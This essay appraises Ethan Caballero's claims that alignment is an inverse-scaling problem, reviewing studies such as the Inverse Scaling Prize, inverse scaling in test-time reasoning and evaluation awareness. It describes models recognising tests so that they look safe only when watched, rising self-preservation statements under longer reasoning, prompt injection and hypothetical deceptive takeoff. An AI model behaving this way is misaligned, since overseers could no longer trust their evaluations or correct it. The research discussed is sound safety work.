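All three lost their leaders to much larger firms in 2024. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and part of its team in June, and Google rehired the two founders of Character.AI in August. Each of the larger firms also paid to license the start-up's technology. Character.AI continued as a companion chatbot service, but it went bankrupt in 2026 and put its platform up for sale.

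He would have done better here to apply his rule about funding than to rely on his respect for the founders. More than $60 million each was a lot for new companies in 2022, but Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. He also repeated a joke by the researcher Leo Gao that the world needed thousands of language-model start-ups so that no one could raise enough money for a really big supercomputer, but companies raised that much anyway.

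Much of the money now comes from customers, a source Caballero did not mention. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. Todd put them at $100 billion by July, and Anthropic alone at around $65 billion in September. However, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

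## Was he right that alignment is a problem of inverse scaling?

Caballero divided measures of downstream performance into those that improve steadily with scale, which people call capabilities, and those that may not, which he considered alignment. "All alignment is inverse scaling problems," he told The Inside View. Inverse scaling usually means that a measure gets worse as models grow, but he also included measures that improve for a long time and then get worse.

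His examples of a late decline were interpretability (how well people can understand a model's internals) and controllability (how well they can steer it). Interpretability was still improving with scale in 2022. He mentioned CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text, whose internal concepts had become easier for people to understand. He thought this trend might reverse once a model's concepts went beyond human understanding, as calculus is beyond a dog's. This was a thought experiment, and he had no data showing a reversal.

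If reversals like this happen, they strengthen his case that safety research needs a formula for extrapolation. A BNSL can follow a curve that changes direction, so a researcher could in principle fit one to a safety method's results on small models and predict whether the method would still work on much larger ones.

The paper gives little evidence that this works for alignment. The curve it presents as an alignment result comes from a language model trained on human feedback to be helpful. Helpfulness is the part of alignment most like a capability, so this was an easy case.

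Caballero himself said the main difficulty is measurement, a point he credited to the researchers Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt. A scaling curve needs something to measure, and if a deceptive system behaves well until it can gain from behaving badly, nobody knows which test would expose it. He suggested that thought experiments might help find the right tests. He also mentioned a proposal to look inside models for the mechanisms of deception, but that relies on interpretability, which he expected to fail in superintelligent systems. In their 2023 slides, Caballero and colleagues name data and measurement as the probable bottleneck for alignment, a more modest position than his slogan.

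### The Inverse Scaling Prize and its successors

In 2022, a public contest offered money for tasks on which larger language models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes 99 entries and 11 winners, each of which received a third prize of $5,000. The organisers awarded no second or grand prizes, largely because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

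In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence that contained a typo. Small models usually copied the sentence exactly, while larger ones more often corrected the typo. In another, the model had to judge whether a person had been right to take a bet. In the ten worked examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, but in the final question a bad bet happened to win. Small models guessed at random, while many larger ones followed the misleading pattern and judged the bet by its outcome.

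Most of these trends did not last. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Wei and colleagues suggested that medium-sized models learn to do an easier, wrong task, and that the largest models learn to ignore it. The recoveries were often weak, and on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest. On the betting task, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100 percent with GPT-4.

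One task followed the pattern Caballero feared. It tested prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions contained in text it should treat only as data. Resistance improved with scale at first and then got worse. Prompt injection is a practical security problem, so this task is better evidence for his view than the other ten.

The contest supports him on one point, that a trend among small models can reverse in either direction. But most of the winning tasks tested ordinary skills, such as understanding the word "not" or rounding a number, so inverse scaling is not specific to alignment. Nobody could reliably predict the reversals, either. McKenzie and colleagues wrote that they did not know how to predict the scale at which the trend on a given task would reverse.

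In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues found that models can become less accurate when they reason longer before answering. In one task, they asked models to count a few fruits, such as an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent accurate when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent with five distractions when it chose its own reasoning length. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier. The old prize tasks showed little of this effect, so longer reasoning and larger models seem to cause different failures.

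Gema and colleagues also tested the models on questions about safety. Claude Sonnet 4's answers expressed more concern for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. This result is closer to what Caballero meant by alignment, but other models did not show the same pattern.

Larger models still do worse on some ordinary questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 such problems, which make up 4 to 11 percent of each benchmark. On these problems, the smaller Llama models scored 48 to 68 percent and the larger ones 41 to 54 percent. Chance may account for some of the gap, because the comparison covers only problems on which larger models did worse.

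### Tests that models recognise

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks, and equally often in tests it fails to recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 20 percent of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8 percent. If a later model recognises 90 percent, they will measure 1 percent, even though it misbehaves just as often in real use. A BNSL fitted to those scores might predict later scores perfectly and still give a false picture of the models' safety.

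McKenzie and colleagues expected something like this in 2023, when they wrote that deception might show inverse scaling if larger models were better at telling when they were being evaluated. Nobody had yet found such a case, and McKenzie and colleagues thought the models of the time probably could not tell when they were being evaluated.

Models can now often make the distinction, but researchers disagree about how the ability grows. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary requests. The probes worked better on larger models, and the improvement followed a power law.

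The evidence for that law is weak. Chaudhary and colleagues left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. Of the four remaining families, two contributed only two sizes each and a third only one. A probe also cannot do better than perfect separation, so a rising power law in their measure must eventually break. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked at 11 models with more sizes in each family. As models within a family grew, the signal sometimes rose and then fell, and sometimes weakened. He concluded that a simple universal power law does not hold.

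A probe can also succeed even if the model doesn't act on the difference. Manek found that the internal signal was consistently stronger than any sign of it in the models' behaviour. The signal may reflect only layout, because many tests look like exams. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that small models rely mostly on such surface features, and larger ones increasingly on the content of the situation. Evaluators can easily change a test's format, but making every detail of a situation convincing is much harder.

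The problem has already interfered with safety assessments. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of a leading model because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was in a test. This differs from Caballero's worry that nobody would know which test to run, because the evaluator had tests but could not trust the results.

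### Does the label help?

"Inverse scaling" may only be a new name for alignment, and using the name doesn't help anyone make a model honest. If alignment means whatever fails to improve steadily with scale, then any safety problem that scale solves no longer counts as alignment, and no result could show that Caballero was wrong.

It also misses some dangers. Suppose a larger model betrays its users a tenth as often as a smaller one, but does a hundred times as much damage each time. The expected harm is then ten times greater, even though the betrayal rate has improved with scale. Caballero could reply that expected harm is the right thing to plot, but someone would then have to estimate the damage, which no behavioural test measures directly.

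The best defence of his view is that it sets a standard for safety research: researchers should test a method at several scales and show that the benefit will last, instead of reporting one success on a small model. Testing at several scales has already revealed two trends that a test at one size would have missed. McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback reversed a trend where larger models repeated common misconceptions more often, and other work in which the same kind of training introduced political biases that grew with model size.

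Caballero was therefore right about how to check a safety method when a trustworthy measurement exists. But his claim is too broad to be a useful definition of alignment, and it helps least with deception, which he considered the hardest part.

### First deceptions and self-improvement

The second interview covered the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI's capabilities jump and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Caballero thought his formula could give warning of a smooth break. Trazzi asked whether the many training runs needed near the break might themselves produce a deceptive AI. Caballero found this plausible, but said the change would not be dramatic until after the break.

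The formula mostly supports his claim. In the earlier example of a smooth break, the error is 24 percent below the old trend at the break and 84 percent below it at a hundred times that scale. Still, the warning comes from models whose behaviour has already begun to change. If that behaviour is deception, researchers may not recognise it in their data.

They also discussed which would come first, rapid self-improvement or a "sinister stumble", meaning an AI's first failed attempt at deception. The podcast's chapter title and the heading in Trazzi's written highlights contradict each other on this, but Caballero said he did not believe that "really, really fast" self-improvement would come before a stumble. He reasoned that an AI's first attempt would be imperfect and that people would still be involved. Engineers check on a very large training run every few days, if only because it costs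 so much.

He gave other reasons to doubt a sudden takeoff. An AI that gained access to many more servers could run more copies of itself, but it could not train much faster, because training across scattered machines was inefficient. He expected software to improve first, in jumps but with a limit, and hardware to improve later, more smoothly and with less of a limit.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is well short of such a takeoff. Even if the stumble does come first, people who catch one attempt at deception may miss the next, especially if later models are better at recognising tests.

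When Trazzi asked how optimistic he was, Caballero placed himself near the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, between the pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said deceptive AI would probably be "really hard".

### Should safety researchers join the richest laboratory?

Caballero's advice followed from his belief that competition would select the fastest path to AGI. He told The Inside View that people who care about alignment should work out which organisation will have the best funding for supercomputers, "infiltrate" it, and reduce the cost of making its systems safe.

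The advice depends on guessing correctly who will be richest. Someone who relied on Caballero's own judgments in 2022 might have avoided OpenAI, which he called a small actor, and joined one of three start-ups that lost their leaders two years later.

Trazzi was glad that OpenAI employed people from effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously. Caballero replied that the most committed of them had already left to found Anthropic. Their departure looked like a mistake by his rule, since they had given up their influence at a better-funded company. Yet Anthropic has since become one of the leading laboratories. Its founders gained more control over safety than they would have had as employees, but they also added another competitor to the race.

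Safety researchers who do join a rich laboratory can do only what the company supports. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that OpenAI had given products priority over safety, and moved to Anthropic.
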